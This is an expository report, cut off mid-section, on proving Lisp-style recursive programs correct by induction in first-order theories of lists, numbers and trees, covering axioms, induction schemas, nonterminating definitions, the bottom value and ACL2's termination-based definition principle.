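# Proving programs correct by induction over axiomatised data: what the proofs guarantee about termination and correctness

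## Programs as statements that can be proved

Program verification uses mathematical proof, rather than trial runs, to establish what a program does. One of its oldest methods applies to programs that work on numbers, lists or trees. The method translates a program into a few sentences of first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists", and adds axioms, which are sentences that describe the data. A person or a machine can then use these sentences and axioms to prove by induction that the program halts and that its output is correct. Researchers developed the method between 1961 and 1979, mostly for Lisp, a programming language whose basic data are lists.

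A proof of this kind is as certain as other mathematics, but it proves only one particular statement about a mathematical function, in one particular theory. The program that runs on a machine is distinct from that function. The question for the rest of this report is therefore what exactly one knows when such a proof exists.

### One list at a time, or all lists at once

A program that joins two lists will serve as the first example. Write Nil for the empty list and Cons(a, t) for the list that has the item a in front of the list t, so that [1, 2] is Cons(1, Cons(2, Nil)). The joining program, which Lisp programmers call append, has two lines:

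```
append(Nil, v)        = v
append(Cons(a, t), v) = Cons(a, append(t, v))
```

If the first list is empty, append returns the second list. Otherwise it joins the rest of the first list to the second list and puts the first item in front of the result. Joining [1, 2] to [3] gives Cons(1, append([2], [3])), then Cons(1, Cons(2, append(Nil, [3]))), and then [1, 2, 3].

Appending the empty list to any list u should leave it unchanged, so append(u, Nil) should equal u. Each test checks this for only one list, and there are infinitely many. A tester might try Nil, [7], [1, 2] and a list of a thousand items, but a faulty program that loses an item only from lists of more than a million items would pass all these tests. In *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation* (1962), John McCarthy described debugging as "the testing of a program on cases one hopes are typical", and thought this hope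 was often vain. He wanted programmers to prove that a program meets its specification, and to have a computer check the proof.

The proof that append(t, Nil) = t for every list t has two parts. In the base case, t is empty, and the first line of the program gives append(Nil, Nil) = Nil. The induction step assumes that the claim holds for a list t and shows that it also holds for Cons(a, t), where a is any item. By the second line of the program, append(Cons(a, t), Nil) equals Cons(a, append(t, Nil)), which equals Cons(a, t) by the assumption about t.

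The base case and the induction step together prove the property for every list. The base case proves it for the empty list, and the step extends it to every list of one item, then to every list of two items, and so on. This covers all lists because each is built from Nil by finitely many uses of Cons. The method is called mathematical induction, and it allows a finite proof to cover infinitely many inputs.

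Some facts can be proved without induction. The equation append(Nil, v) = v is the first line of the program, whereas append(v, Nil) = v requires induction because the program takes apart only its first list. Cartwright and McCarthy (1979) present the two facts together for this reason in *Recursive Programs as Functions in a First Order Theory*.

### Theories, models and data

The argument above relied on an understanding of what lists are. Before a machine can check the argument, we have to write that understanding down.

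Constructors are the operations that build data. Lists have two, Nil and Cons. The natural numbers also have two, 0 and the successor operation, which adds one. In *Proving properties of programs by structural induction* (1969), Rod Burstall pairs every constructor with a function that returns the components and a test for whether an item came from that constructor. For the successor operation, these are the predecessor function and the test for being non-zero. Burstall's data are always finite constructions, which excludes circular lists, where following the tail leads back to the start.

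An axiom is a sentence that a theory accepts without proof, such as "Cons(a, t) is never Nil" or "the first item of Cons(a, t) is a". A first-order theory is a set of axioms in a logic whose "for all" and "there exists" range over individual data items. Such a logic can express "for every list u, append(u, Nil) = u" but not "for every property of lists", because a property is not a data item. Induction is meant to work for any property, so a first-order theory cannot state it as a single axiom. It uses an induction schema instead, which is a template that yields one axiom for each property the theory's language can express.

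A model of a theory is a universe of objects and functions in which all the axioms are true. For example, a theory of numbers might have two axioms, that 0 is not the successor of anything and that different numbers have different successors. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are the intended model, which logicians call the standard model. But the numbers 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2 and so on are also a model if "successor" still means adding one. Both axioms hold, even though repeatedly adding one to 0 never gives ½.

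Whatever follows from the axioms is true in every model, including the unwanted ones. These two axioms therefore do not imply that every number except 0 is a successor, since ½ is a counterexample. With induction, the proof is easy. The base case holds because the statement exempts 0, and the step holds because the successor of a number is a successor. The universe with the halves is therefore no longer a model. Masami Hagiya and Takafumi Sakurai make the general point in *Foundation of Logic Programming Based on Inductive Definition* (1984) that clauses describing how zero and successor generate the numbers do not determine the numbers until an induction schema is added. Even then, some stranger models remain, as discussed in a later section.

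That leaves the program. A recursive program is a function defined by an equation in which the function may call itself, like the second line of append. Another is the factorial, which multiplies the numbers from 1 to n:

```
n! = if n = 0 then 1 else n × (n − 1)!
```

A programmer reads the line as an instruction for computing. The decisive move of the whole method is to read it as a plain mathematical equation, true for every n, and to add it to the axioms for the data. Proving something about the program is then ordinary algebra with some induction, and no special logic of programs is necessary. (The move is safe for append and for the factorial on natural numbers. For a program that may run for ever it needs care.)

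### What "correct" means

A program is correct only relative to a specification, a formula that defines which inputs are allowed and how the output must relate to the input. For append, one specification allows any two lists and requires the output to contain the items of the first list followed by the items of the second, with each list's items in their original order.

It is easy to forget to state which inputs a claim about a program covers. Robert Cartwright's Stanford doctoral thesis, *A Practical Formal Semantic Definition and Verification System for Typed LISP* (1976), gives the example of the claim that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The obvious way to write this is reverse(reverse(x)) = x, for every x. That is false in Lisp because x ranges over all Lisp data, including atoms, which are bare symbols and not lists. Any atom other than NIL is a counterexample.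 The program needs no change, but the statement must begin "if x is a list".

A program is partially correct if, whenever it halts on an allowed input, its output meets the specification. It is totally correct if it also halts on every allowed input. For example, suppose a specification allows every integer as input and requires an output of at least 1. The factorial program is partially correct for this specification, because its output is at least 1 whenever it halts. It is not totally correct, because given −1 it calls itself on −2, then on −3, and so on, never reaching 0, where it would stop. If the specification allows only natural numbers as input, the program is totally correct.

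Partial correctness can be worth very little. A program with the single line f(n) = f(n) calls itself for ever on every input. It never produces an output, so it never produces a wrong one, and it is partially correct for every specification. It therefore matters whether a program described as "proved correct" has been proved partially or totally correct.

### From McCarthy to a theory of data and programs

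McCarthy, who had designed Lisp, started this line of work. In *A Basis for a Mathematical Theory of Computation*, a conference paper of May 1961 that was later corrected and extended, he complained that Turing machines and the other standard accounts of computation had artificial features that made it hard to prove things about algorithms. His 1962 paper gave a method of proof called recursion induction. If two functions both satisfy the equation that defines a program, they agree on every input on which the program halts. McCarthy's example was a factorial program with a running product, g(n, s), which returns s when n is 0 and otherwise calls g(n − 1, n × s). The function n! × s satisfies the same equation, so g(n, s) = n! × s wherever g halts. McCarthy took for granted that g halts on the natural numbers, and admitted that there was "still a gap" in proving termination.

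Burstall did induction on the data rather than the program, as in the proof about append. Such a proof shows that a property holds of the simplest items, and that it holds of an item whenever it holds of everything inside it. Using this structural induction, a name he took from the logicians Haskell Curry and Robert Feys, he proved correct a program that sorts a list by way of a tree, and a small compiler for expressions. He wrote the proofs for people and left out the detail a computer would need, because he feared that insisting on mechanical checking too early would delay the discovery of good techniques. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, also working in Edinburgh, soon mechanised the induction. The program that Moore (1973) describes in *Computational Logic* was given only the Lisp definitions and the theorem, chose what to do induction on, and took about ten seconds per proof. Boyer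 and Moore (1975) explain that a Lisp interpreter "runs" the theorem, and the places where it gets stuck suggest the induction to try.

Boyer and Moore had already put a program's equations next to axioms for its data, but they assumed that every function in the program halts on every input. Cartwright objected that if a function does not halt, a theorem the prover has certified may be false, and that the system had no way to detect this. Moore's theorems were also Lisp expressions. Cartwright wanted to state them in full first-order logic, arguing that mathematicians already understood it thoroughly and that proofs in it stay close to informal ones.

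Cartwright's thesis builds a separate first-order theory for each program. The programmer first declares the types of data, for instance that a natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number, and the theory gets axioms and a form of induction to match. Cartwright shows the practical benefit with two proofs that append(x, Nil) = x, one by induction on lists and the other by induction on Lisp data in general. The second is longer and harder to follow because it must also consider and dismiss all the data that are not lists. Once the program's equations were added to the theory, a user could guide Cartwright's interactive verifier to proofs of total correctness for a merge sort and a simple compiler, and to a proof that a unification algorithm (a procedure for making two formulas match) always terminates.

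Clark and Tärnlund (1977), in *A First Order Theory of Data and Programs*, approached the same idea from logic programming, where programs are already logical statements. By Hagiya and Sakurai's account, they defined both data and programs by first-order recursion equations and added an induction schema for each kind of data. Partial correctness, termination and the equivalence of two programs can then all be stated in the same logic. Hagiya and Sakurai objected that the user supplied the schema separately, and in general nothing guaranteed that it fitted the definitions. Their own system derived the schema from the definitions. Such proofs can be much longer than the programs they verify. Robert Stärk later built LPTP, an interactive prover for logic programs based on a first-order theory with induction. The largest program it had verified was 635 lines long, including the specification,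 and the formal proof was 13,128 lines long.

Cartwright and McCarthy gave the approach its general form for Lisp-style programs. Building on Cartwright's thesis, they added an object called "bottom" to the ordinary data to stand for the value of a computation that never ends. Every recursive program then defines a function with a value for every input, and one can add its equation to the theory before knowing whether the program halts. To prove that append halts on all lists, one proves that append(u, v) is always a list, because bottom is not a list. The proof uses the same induction as before. If u is Nil, the result is v, which is a list. If u is an item followed by t, and append(t, v) is a list, then putting the item in front of append(t, v) also gives a list. In their words, one proves totality "in the same way as other properties". For programs like append, this closes the gap that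 McCarthy left in 1962.

They claimed another advantage over Floyd–Hoare reasoning, the better-known method of attaching conditions to points in a program with loops. A first-order theory, they said, can also state that two programs compute the same function, which the Floyd–Hoare formalisms could not express. Neither paper treats a proof as removing all doubt about a program. Cartwright complained that researchers had been careless about the logic underlying their verification systems, and warned that a proof of correctness can be trusted only if the system that produced it is correct, including both its method and the software that checks the proofs.

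## Axioms for data and the induction they justify

For a machine to check the proof about append, the axioms must supply every fact about lists that the proof uses.

### Axioms for lists

Four kinds of axiom describe how Nil and Cons behave. They hold for all items a and b and all lists s, t and u.

```
distinctness     Nil ≠ Cons(a, t)
injectivity      if Cons(a, t) = Cons(b, s), then a = b and t = s
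exhaustiveness   u = Nil, or u = Cons(a, t) for some a and t
acyclicity       t ≠ Cons(a, t),  t ≠ Cons(a, Cons(b, t)),  and so on
```

Injectivity means that a list determines its first item and its tail, the list of remaining items. Accounts of Lisp usually derive this from the axioms head(Cons(a, t)) = a and tail(Cons(a, t)) = t, where head and tail are Lisp's car and cdr. If Cons(a, t) = Cons(b, s), taking the head of both sides gives a = b, and taking the tail gives t = s.

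Acyclicity is an infinite set of axioms, one for each length of cycle. It does not follow from the other three axioms, because a circular list L with L = Cons(7, L) satisfies those three. A Lisp programmer can make such a list by overwriting the end of a list with a pointer to its beginning. *Proving Facts About LISP Programs* (1980), a draft textbook chapter, uses the corresponding fact about Lisp data as its first example of a truth that needs induction.

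### Why these axioms cannot prove the fact about append

With the two lines of append added, the axioms prove append([1, 2], Nil) = [1, 2] and the same kind of equation for any other list written out in full, but they do not prove the general statement that append(u, Nil) = u for every list u. To show this, it is enough to find one model that satisfies the axioms and both lines of the program but makes the general statement false.

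Suppose there is only one item, written *. The ordinary lists are then Nil, [*], [*, *] and so on. Add a list eₖ for every integer k, and let Cons(*, eₖ) be eₖ₊₁. All four kinds of axiom still hold. No use of Cons gives Nil, and different lists give different results. Each eₖ is a Cons, since it equals Cons(*, eₖ₋₁). Adding items to eₖ always increases k, so no list is its own tail. But repeatedly taking tails from e₀ gives e₋₁, e₋₂ and so on, and never reaches Nil.

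Now let append work as usual when its first list is ordinary, and let append(eₖ, v) be eₖ₊₁ for every v. The first line of the program concerns only Nil, so it holds. The second line requires append(Cons(*, eₖ), v) to equal Cons(*, append(eₖ, v)). The left side is append(eₖ₊₁, v) and the right side is Cons(*, eₖ₊₁), and both equal eₖ₊₂. The axioms and the program both hold, but append(e₀, Nil) is e₁ rather than e₀, so the axioms cannot prove the claim. They describe only single steps of construction, and they allow lists that cannot be reached from Nil in a finite number of steps.

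### The list induction schema

The missing principle is the induction schema for lists:

```
if   P(Nil),
and  for every item a and list t, P(t) implies P(Cons(a, t)),
then P(u) for every list u
```

P is a placeholder. Putting a formula in its place produces an axiom. For the fact about append, the formula to put in place of P(u) is append(u, Nil) = u, and the earlier informal proof becomes:

```
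1. append(Nil, Nil) = Nil                      append, first line
2. append(t, Nil) = t                          assumption about t
3. append(Cons(a, t), Nil)
     = Cons(a, append(t, Nil))                 append, second line
4.   = Cons(a, t)                              by 2
5. if append(t, Nil) = t,
   then append(Cons(a, t), Nil) = Cons(a, t)   from 2 to 4
6. append(u, Nil) = u for every list u         induction, from 1 and 5
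```

Line 2 is an assumption about a single list t, and line 5 makes it the "if" of a conditional. The final result therefore does not depend on it, and the proof is not circular. Since the argument used no special fact about a or t, line 5 holds for all items and lists, as the induction axiom requires. A machine can check each line by comparing symbols. The draft chapter gives nearly the same proof and reports that a proof checker had confirmed most of the proofs in it.

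This induction axiom is false in the universe with the extra lists. Both of its premises are true there, because the claim about append holds for Nil, and whenever it holds for a list t, it also holds for Cons(*, t). But the conclusion fails at e₀. Adding the schema therefore removes that universe from the models, though some other universes with extra lists remain, as a later section explains.

The schema also makes two of the four kinds of axiom redundant. Exhaustiveness follows by induction on "u is Nil or a Cons". For the simplest case of acyclicity, take P(t) to be "t ≠ Cons(a, t) for every a". Distinctness gives P(Nil). For the step, assume P(t) and suppose that Cons(c, t) = Cons(a, Cons(c, t)) for some a. By injectivity the tails are equal, so t = Cons(c, t), which contradicts P(t). The same argument works for longer cycles. *Axiomatic data type specifications* (D. J. Moore and B.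 Russell, 1981) explores whether the axioms of a first-order theory of lists are independent, meaning that none follows from the others, and whether the theory is consistent and complete. Redundancy does no harm in everyday proving, and Cartwright and McCarthy kept their axioms "highly redundant" to make proofs convenient.

### From a data definition to its schema

The list schema generalises to any data type defined by constructors. The general schema has one premise for each constructor. In each premise, P must hold for the constructor's result whenever it holds for all the arguments that belong to the type being defined. Arguments of other types can take any value, and nothing is assumed about them. Cons takes an item and a list, so its premise has one hypothesis, about the list. Nil takes no arguments, so its premise has no hypothesis and is the base case.

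| Data | Constructors | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Three named blocks | A, B, C | P(A); P(B); P(C) |
| Natural numbers | 0, S(n) | P(0); P(n) implies P(S(n)) |
| Lists | Nil, Cons(a, t) | P(Nil); P(t) implies P(Cons(a, t)) |
| Binary trees | Leaf(a), Node(l, r) | P(Leaf(a)); P(l) and P(r) together imply P(Node(l, r)) |

The blocks, an example from Hagiya and Sakurai, have no recursive constructors, so their induction schema is proof by cases. For the natural numbers, with S for successor, the schema is ordinary mathematical induction. A binary tree is either a leaf carrying an item or a node joining two smaller trees, so the premise for Node has two induction hypotheses, one for each subtree.

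A small theorem, adapted from the draft chapter, shows both of them in use. One program counts the leaves of a tree, and another lists the items on them from left to right:

```
leaves(Leaf(a))    = 1
leaves(Node(l, r)) = leaves(l) + leaves(r)

fringe(Leaf(a))    = Cons(a, Nil)
fringe(Node(l, r)) = append(fringe(l), fringe(r))
```

The theorem is that length(fringe(x)) = leaves(x) for every tree x. For a leaf, both sides are 1. For a node with subtrees l and r, the induction hypotheses are that length(fringe(l)) = leaves(l) and length(fringe(r)) = leaves(r). The left side is the length of append(fringe(l), fringe(r)), so the proof needs the lemma that length(append(u, v)) = length(u) + length(v). The lemma turns the left side into length(fringe(l)) + length(fringe(r)), which equals leaves(l) + leaves(r) by the hypotheses, and this is the right side. The lemma is about lists, so its proof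 uses the list schema. When u is Nil, both sides are the length of v, and putting an item in front of u adds one to each side.

### When the hypothesis must reach further back

Some programs take more than one step at a time. Cartwright and McCarthy's example is alt, which keeps every other item of a list, so that alt([1, 2, 3, 4, 5]) is [1, 3, 5]:

```
alt(Nil)                 = Nil
alt(Cons(a, Nil))        = Cons(a, Nil)
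alt(Cons(a, Cons(b, t))) = Cons(a, alt(t))
```

In this theory, proving that alt(u) is always a list amounts to proving that the program halts. The obvious induction on u fails because, for the list Cons(a, Cons(b, t)), the hypothesis covers only alt(Cons(b, t)), but the program calls alt(t).

Course-of-values induction supplies a stronger hypothesis. Call v a proper tail of u if removing one or more items from the front of u leaves v. The schema is then:

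```
if   for every list u, having P(v) for all proper tails v of u implies P(u),
then P(u) for every list u
```

In the proof about alt, t is a proper tail of Cons(a, Cons(b, t)), so alt(t) is a list by the induction hypothesis, and so is Cons(a, alt(t)). The other two cases follow directly from the program. The schema has no separate base case, but one must still prove P(Nil) without the hypothesis, because Nil has no proper tails.

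Ordinary list induction can prove everything that the course-of-values schema can, even though the schema has a stronger induction hypothesis. Let Q(u) mean that P holds for u and for all its proper tails, and assume the premise of the course-of-values schema. Nil has no proper tails, so the premise gives P(Nil), and hence Q(Nil). Now assume Q(t). The proper tails of Cons(a, t) are t itself and the proper tails of t, and P holds for all of these by Q(t). The premise then gives P(Cons(a, t)), and hence Q(Cons(a, t)). By ordinary induction, Q(u) holds for every list u, and therefore so does P(u).

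Course-of-values induction is more convenient than ordinary induction. Ordinary induction can handle alt if one thinks to prove a larger statement, that alt(t) is a list and that alt(Cons(a, t)) is a list for every a. With course-of-values induction, it is enough to prove that alt(t) is a list. The schema also has versions for trees, where the hypothesis covers all proper subtrees, and for numbers, where it covers all smaller numbers. Each version needs a relation that is not among the constructors, such as "is a tail of". Cartwright and McCarthy add this one by an axiom: v is a tail of u exactly when v = u, or u is not Nil and v is a tail of the tail of u.

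### Infinitely many axioms or one

The list schema contains the placeholder P, so it stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula and each choice of induction variable. A proof checker only has to recognise whether a given line results from substituting a formula for P, so it need not store the axioms.

In second-order logic, "for all" can range over properties as well as data items, so a single axiom can begin "for every property P of lists" and continue like the schema. This axiom is much stronger than the schema because it covers every subcollection of the lists, while the schema covers only those that some formula picks out. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so a language with an ordinary alphabet has only as many formulas as there are natural numbers. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that an infinite collection of lists has more subcollections than that.

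The second-order axiom rules out extra lists like e₀ because it applies to the property "u can be built from Nil by finitely many uses of Cons". Nil has this property, and if t has it, so does Cons(a, t). The axiom therefore implies that every list has it. No first-order formula expresses this property in every model, so no instance of the schema rules out the extra lists in the same way.

*Representation of Recursive Programs in First Order Logic* (McCarthy, 1978) explains why one might still choose the weaker principle, even though D. C. Cooper had characterised recursive programs in second-order logic in 1969. First-order logic is complete, meaning that a fixed set of checkable rules can derive everything that follows from given axioms. Second-order logic has no such set of rules. If a first-order theory fails to prove something true, its axioms are insufficient, and one can add more without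 changing the logic. Programs that check first-order proofs also already existed.

The strength of an induction schema depends on the language of the theory. When append joins the theory, P can be a formula that mentions append, and the proof of append(u, Nil) = u needs such a formula. By a standard result of logic, no first-order sentence about Nil and Cons alone distinguishes the universe with the extra lists eₖ from the ordinary lists of a single item. Every induction axiom that mentions only Nil and Cons is therefore true in that universe, where append(u, Nil) = u is false. When a new program is added to a theory, the induction schema must include formulas that mention the program, or the theory may be too weak to prove even simple facts about it.

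### Where the schema comes from

Clark and Tärnlund paired their induction schema with an "if and only if" definition of the data. For lists, the definition would be that u is a list if and only if u is Nil or u is Cons(a, t) for some list t. Hagiya and Sakurai objected that the schema and the definition need not match.

A mismatch can be disastrous. Imagine that a programmer adds a third constructor, Unread, for a list whose contents are still on disk, and updates the definition but leaves the schema with its two old premises. Take P(u) to be "u ≠ Unread". Different constructors give different results, so P holds for Nil and for every Cons(a, t), and the schema yields that no list is Unread. By the definition, Unread is a list. From this contradiction one can derive any statement at all, including the correctness of every program. (The opposite slip, a schema with a premise too many, is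 sound but makes proofs harder or impossible.)

Hagiya and Sakurai derive the schema from a definition of lists by two rules: Nil is a list, and if t is a list then so is Cons(a, t). A general principle, which they call production elimination, treats these rules as the only way to form a list. By this principle, if both rules still hold when some property replaces "is a list", then every list has that property, which is list induction.

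They show the difference with a statement called False, defined as "False if and only if False". This definition holds whether False is true or false, so it doesn't determine which. Written as a rule, it becomes "from False, infer False". To prove by production elimination that False implies some statement F, one replaces False with F in the rule and checks the result, "from F, infer F", which is trivially correct. False therefore implies every statement, including a contradiction, so it is false. This matches the intention that a statement supported only by itself is never established.

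The same gap allows the extra lists eₖ. By the "if and only if" definition, e₀ is a list exactly when e₋₁ is, e₋₁ exactly when e₋₂ is, and so on without end. The definition therefore holds whether all of them are lists or none are. Production elimination selects the smallest collection that obeys the rules, which logicians call the least fixed point.

This treatment does not work for every rule. For a statement Liar, the rule "from not-Liar, infer Liar" leads to a contradiction. Production elimination, with not-Liar as the property, shows that Liar implies not-Liar, so not-Liar is true, and the rule then gives Liar. Hagiya and Sakurai therefore assign each defined notion a level. A definition may refer to its own notion in a direct condition like "t is a list", but it may negate only notions from lower levels, whose definitions are already complete. After looking at existing programs in the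 logic programming language Prolog, they came to believe that almost all the purely logical ones satisfy this restriction.

One principle yields many induction schemas. For example, course-of-values induction on numbers comes from a rule whose condition contains a "for all": y qualifies if y is a number and every smaller number qualifies. To use this rule for induction on numbers, one must first prove that every number qualifies, but this is an ordinary proof inside the system.

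The objection is strongest when people write schemas by hand. For data defined by constructors, the recipe given earlier is already mechanical, and a prover that works from type declarations, as Cartwright's did, rules out the mistake with Unread.

### What a machine can decide about lists

Induction requires someone, or some program, to choose P, but a machine can settle every question about the list constructors alone by a fixed procedure. In *Reasoning About Recursively Defined Data Structures*, Oppen (1978) considers the theory of Cons, head and tail, with acyclicity as an axiom schema. He gives a fast procedure for deciding whether a list of equations and inequations, with no "for all" or "there exists", can be true together. The procedure draws a graph with a point for each expression and arrows to its parts. It merges the points of expressions that the equations make equal, then merges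 the corresponding parts of equal expressions, and merges expressions whose corresponding parts are all equal. If a cycle appears, or if two expressions that should differ have merged, the statements are inconsistent.

Given Cons(a, t) = Cons(b, s) and t = Cons(c, s), for example, the procedure merges t with s. This would make s equal to Cons(c, s), which is a cycle, so the procedure rejects the two equations as inconsistent. It runs in time proportional to the length of the input, and Oppen suggested using it in theorem provers such as Boyer and Moore's.

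The theory of Lisp list structure remains decidable when formulas can include "for all" and "there exists", provided that the theory of the atoms is also decidable. Oppen derived this from earlier results on pairing functions, which combine two objects into one as Cons does. However, no decision procedure can handle every formula of length n within 2ⁿ steps, 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, or any taller tower of exponents of fixed height.

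This decidable language cannot express what program verification needs. McCarthy showed that the theory becomes undecidable once one adds the relation "x is a subexpression of y", which holds when x is y itself or occurs somewhere inside it. Relations of this kind make it possible to describe whole computations. A finished computation of alt([1, 2, 3]) = [1, 3] can be written as a table of two entries:

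```
alt([1, 2, 3]) = [1, 3]
alt([3])       = [3]
```

Each entry in the table follows from the program and later entries. The table is itself a list, so "f(x) = y" can be restated as "there exists a table with this entry at the top in which every entry follows from later ones". Requiring the entries to be later prevents an entry from supporting itself, and expressing this requirement takes a relation such as "is a tail of". McCarthy (1978) started from the subexpression relation and used it to define "is a tail of". A year later, Cartwright and McCarthy took the tail relation as basic, remarking that they had not managed to define it from the subexpression relation.

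Either way, a formula without recursion can now define an arbitrary recursive program, and "f(x) has a value for every x" becomes a sentence about data. McCarthy used Oppen's result to show that some such extra relation is unavoidable. If head, tail, Cons and the test for atoms were enough to define every recursive program, Oppen's procedure could decide whether any given program halts on all inputs. No algorithm can do that, by a classic result going back to Turing. So if a language of lists can express, for every program, that it always halts, no procedure can decide all the language's sentences, and proofs of termination have to be found case by case.

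## When a program's definition may be used as an axiom

The proofs about append and alt used each program's own equations as axioms. With some programs, doing this makes the theory worthless. The simplest example that Cartwright and McCarthy give is a program on the integers, which they call Runaway:

```
f(n) = f(n) + 1
```

A program that defines f(0) as f(0) + 1 is useless but harmless. To compute f(0), a machine must first compute f(0), so it never returns a value. If the equation f(0) = f(0) + 1 is instead taken as an axiom of arithmetic, subtracting f(0) from both sides gives the contradiction 0 = 1, and the theory then proves every statement.

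It is tempting to blame the fact that the program never halts, but many programs that run for ever have harmless equations. Three examples come from Manolios and Moore (2003), in *Partial Functions in ACL2*:

```
g(n)      = if n = 0 then Nil else Cons(Nil, g(n − 1))
h(n)      = if n = 0 then Nil else h(n − 1)
offset(n) = if n = 0 then 0   else 1 + offset(n − 1)
```

All three programs halt on the natural numbers and run forever on −1, because subtracting one from a negative number never leads to 0. The equation for g is contradictory. If n is negative, then so is n − 1, and g(n) is one item longer than g(n − 1). It follows by induction on k that, for every negative n, g(n) has more than k items. This is impossible when n is −1 and k is the length of g(−1). But the function that returns Nil for every n satisfies the equation for h, and the function that returns n itself satisfies the equation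 for offset. An equation is safe to add as an axiom if some function with a value for every input satisfies it, because the theory then still has a model.

No algorithm can pick out the safe equations. Manolios and Moore show this by taking any computable function p on the natural numbers and writing a second equation:

```
q(i) = if p(i) = 0 then 0 else q(i) + 1
```

If p(i) is 0 for every i, the function that always returns 0 satisfies the equation for q. If p(i) is nonzero for any i, the equation requires q(i) = q(i) + 1, so no function satisfies it. An algorithm that recognised safe equations could therefore decide whether p is zero everywhere, which is undecidable. A practical rule must reject some harmless definitions, unless the theory is changed so that definitions like Runaway become harmless.

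### A value for computations that never end

Cartwright and McCarthy add to the data the value "bottom" (⊥), introduced earlier for computations that never end. The axioms of arithmetic now apply only to integers, every number-like object is either an integer or ⊥, and adding anything to ⊥ gives ⊥.

With these axioms, Runaway's equation yields the true theorem that f(n) is ⊥ for every n. If f(n) were an integer, it would be one greater than itself, which is impossible. The equation holds when f(n) is ⊥ because ⊥ = ⊥ + 1.

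A strict function, such as addition, returns ⊥ whenever any of its arguments is ⊥. Cartwright and McCarthy make all the basic functions strict except the conditional, which must ignore the branch it does not take because otherwise no recursive program could stop.

A program's test for whether two values are equal never ends if the computation of either value never ends. But the logic needs an equality that is always true or false to express statements such as f(n) = ⊥. The theory therefore has two equalities, the logical "=" and the program's test "equal", which returns T (true), F (false) or ⊥. It also has two conditionals. The logical IF chooses between two values according to whether a sentence is true, and the program's if returns ⊥ when its test does. Cartwright and McCarthy considered adding a third truth value to the logic instead, but decided against it because proofs by cases would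 always need a third case and the existing proof checkers all used ordinary logic.

Confusing the two kinds brings the contradiction back, as this pair of definitions shows:

```
f(x) = IF f(x) = ⊥ THEN T ELSE ⊥
f(x) = if f(x) equal ⊥ then T else ⊥
```

The first definition makes f(x) equal to T if f(x) is ⊥, and ⊥ otherwise, so no function satisfies it. No program could behave this way, because it would have to detect that its own computation never ends. The second definition is harmless because its test always returns ⊥, so f(x) = ⊥ satisfies it. In general, a definition is safe if its right side contains only strict functions and the program's own conditional. A theorem going back to the logician Stephen Kleene then guarantees that the equation has a solution.

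Cartwright and McCarthy called all this a "cheap price" but admitted it was inconvenient. Familiar laws acquire exceptions. For example, 0 × x = 0 is false when x is ⊥, so the law needs the condition that x is an integer.

A second cost affects what a termination proof means. Cartwright and McCarthy discuss this program, which they took from a 1968 work by Morris:

```
morris(x, y) = if x equal 0 then 0 else morris(x − 1, morris(x, y))
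```

Using the equation twice turns morris(2, 1) into an expression of the form morris(0, …), which is 0 whatever the second argument is, even ⊥, so the theory proves that morris(2, 1) is 0. But most Lisp systems compute a function's arguments before they enter the function (call-by-value). Such a system would have to compute the inner morris(2, 1) first, so it would never finish. The theorem is correct under call-by-name, where a machine computes an argument only when it needs it. If a program's function is strict, as append is, it halts on the same inputs under both rules. Otherwise, a proof that f(x) is a number does not guarantee that an ordinary Lisp system will return it.

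### Termination before admission

The second remedy restricts the definitions and leaves the data and the logic unchanged. Boyer and Moore at first assumed that every function halts. *A Computational Logic* replaced that assumption with a rule called the definition principle. An equation for f becomes an axiom only if f is a new name, its parameters are distinct variables, and the right side contains no other variables. The rule also requires a measure, a function from the program's arguments to a well-founded order (one with no infinite descending chain), and a proof that the measure decreases at every recursive call. In the proof for each call, one may assume the outcomes of the tests that lead to it.

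ACL2 is a later prover for a dialect of Lisp, and chip makers such as AMD have used it to check processor designs. It has essentially the same rule. Its manual page *Defun* describes two theorems that a user must prove before using the equation as an axiom: first, that the measure always gives a member of the order, usually a natural number, and second, that the measure falls at each recursive call. For append, the measure can be the length of the first list, so the second theorem is that t is shorter than Cons(a, t). Runaway has no measure, because it calls itself on the same n, and no value in a well-founded order is less than itself.

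A call can satisfy the rule even when one of its arguments is itself a recursive call. Boyer and Moore's example is a program that puts the items on a tree in front of a given list. In the notation used earlier for trees, it is:

```
flatten(Leaf(a), v)    = Cons(a, v)
flatten(Node(l, r), v) = flatten(l, flatten(r, v))
```

The measure is the size of the tree and does not depend on v. It decreases at both calls, since l and r are each smaller than Node(l, r). The equation is not yet an axiom, so nothing is known about the value of flatten(r, v), but that value is used only as the second argument and does not affect the measure.

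Boyer and Moore prove that each equation their rule admits is satisfied by exactly one function. The proof uses partial solutions, which are functions that may lack a value for some inputs. A partial solution must satisfy the equation wherever it has a value, and if it has a value for an input, it must also have values for all inputs with a lower measure.

1. Two partial solutions never disagree. If they did, there would be an input where they disagree but with no disagreement at any smaller input, because the order has no infinite descending chain. The equation calculates the value at this input from values at smaller inputs, and the two solutions agree on those. They must therefore agree at this input too, which is a contradiction.
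2. All the partial solutions can therefore be combined into a single one, F.
3. F has a value for every input. If not, choose an input without a value such that all smaller inputs have one. The right side of the equation then supplies the missing value. Adding it to F gives a larger partial solution, but F already contains them all.

Any function that satisfies the equation is also a partial solution, so it equals F. This is why the rule keeps a theory consistent. If the old axioms are true in a universe where the order really is well-founded, interpreting the new name as F makes the new axiom true there too.

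In nonstandard models, however, a chain of recursive calls that always ends in the standard model may go on forever. *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs* (2026) constructs a definition that halts on all standard data but that no function satisfies in some other models. Adding such a definition as an axiom excludes those models, even though the data axioms allow them. Definitions that the paper calls provably acyclic, such as those whose recursive calls are always on parts of the original argument, avoid this problem because every model has a function that satisfies them.

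The main drawback of the rule is that a program must halt on every object in the universe, including inputs nobody intends to use. The factorial program in ACL2's manual therefore tests whether n is anything other than a positive integer, not just whether n is 0. This has the odd consequence that, in the logic, the factorial of −1 is 1. The programmer can declare that the inputs should be natural numbers, but this declaration is not part of the axiom.

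The rule also rejects harmless definitions such as h, and it is awkward for programs that may legitimately run for ever. An important example is an interpreter, which runs another program until that program halts. ACL2 users traditionally gave an interpreter an extra argument, called a clock, that counted down the remaining steps. The interpreter then always halted, but every theorem about it had to mention the clock.

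Manolios and Moore found that many of these programs need no clock. A definition is tail-recursive if the result of the recursive call is the result of the whole function, with nothing more done to it:

```
f(x) = if test(x) then base(x) else f(step(x))
```

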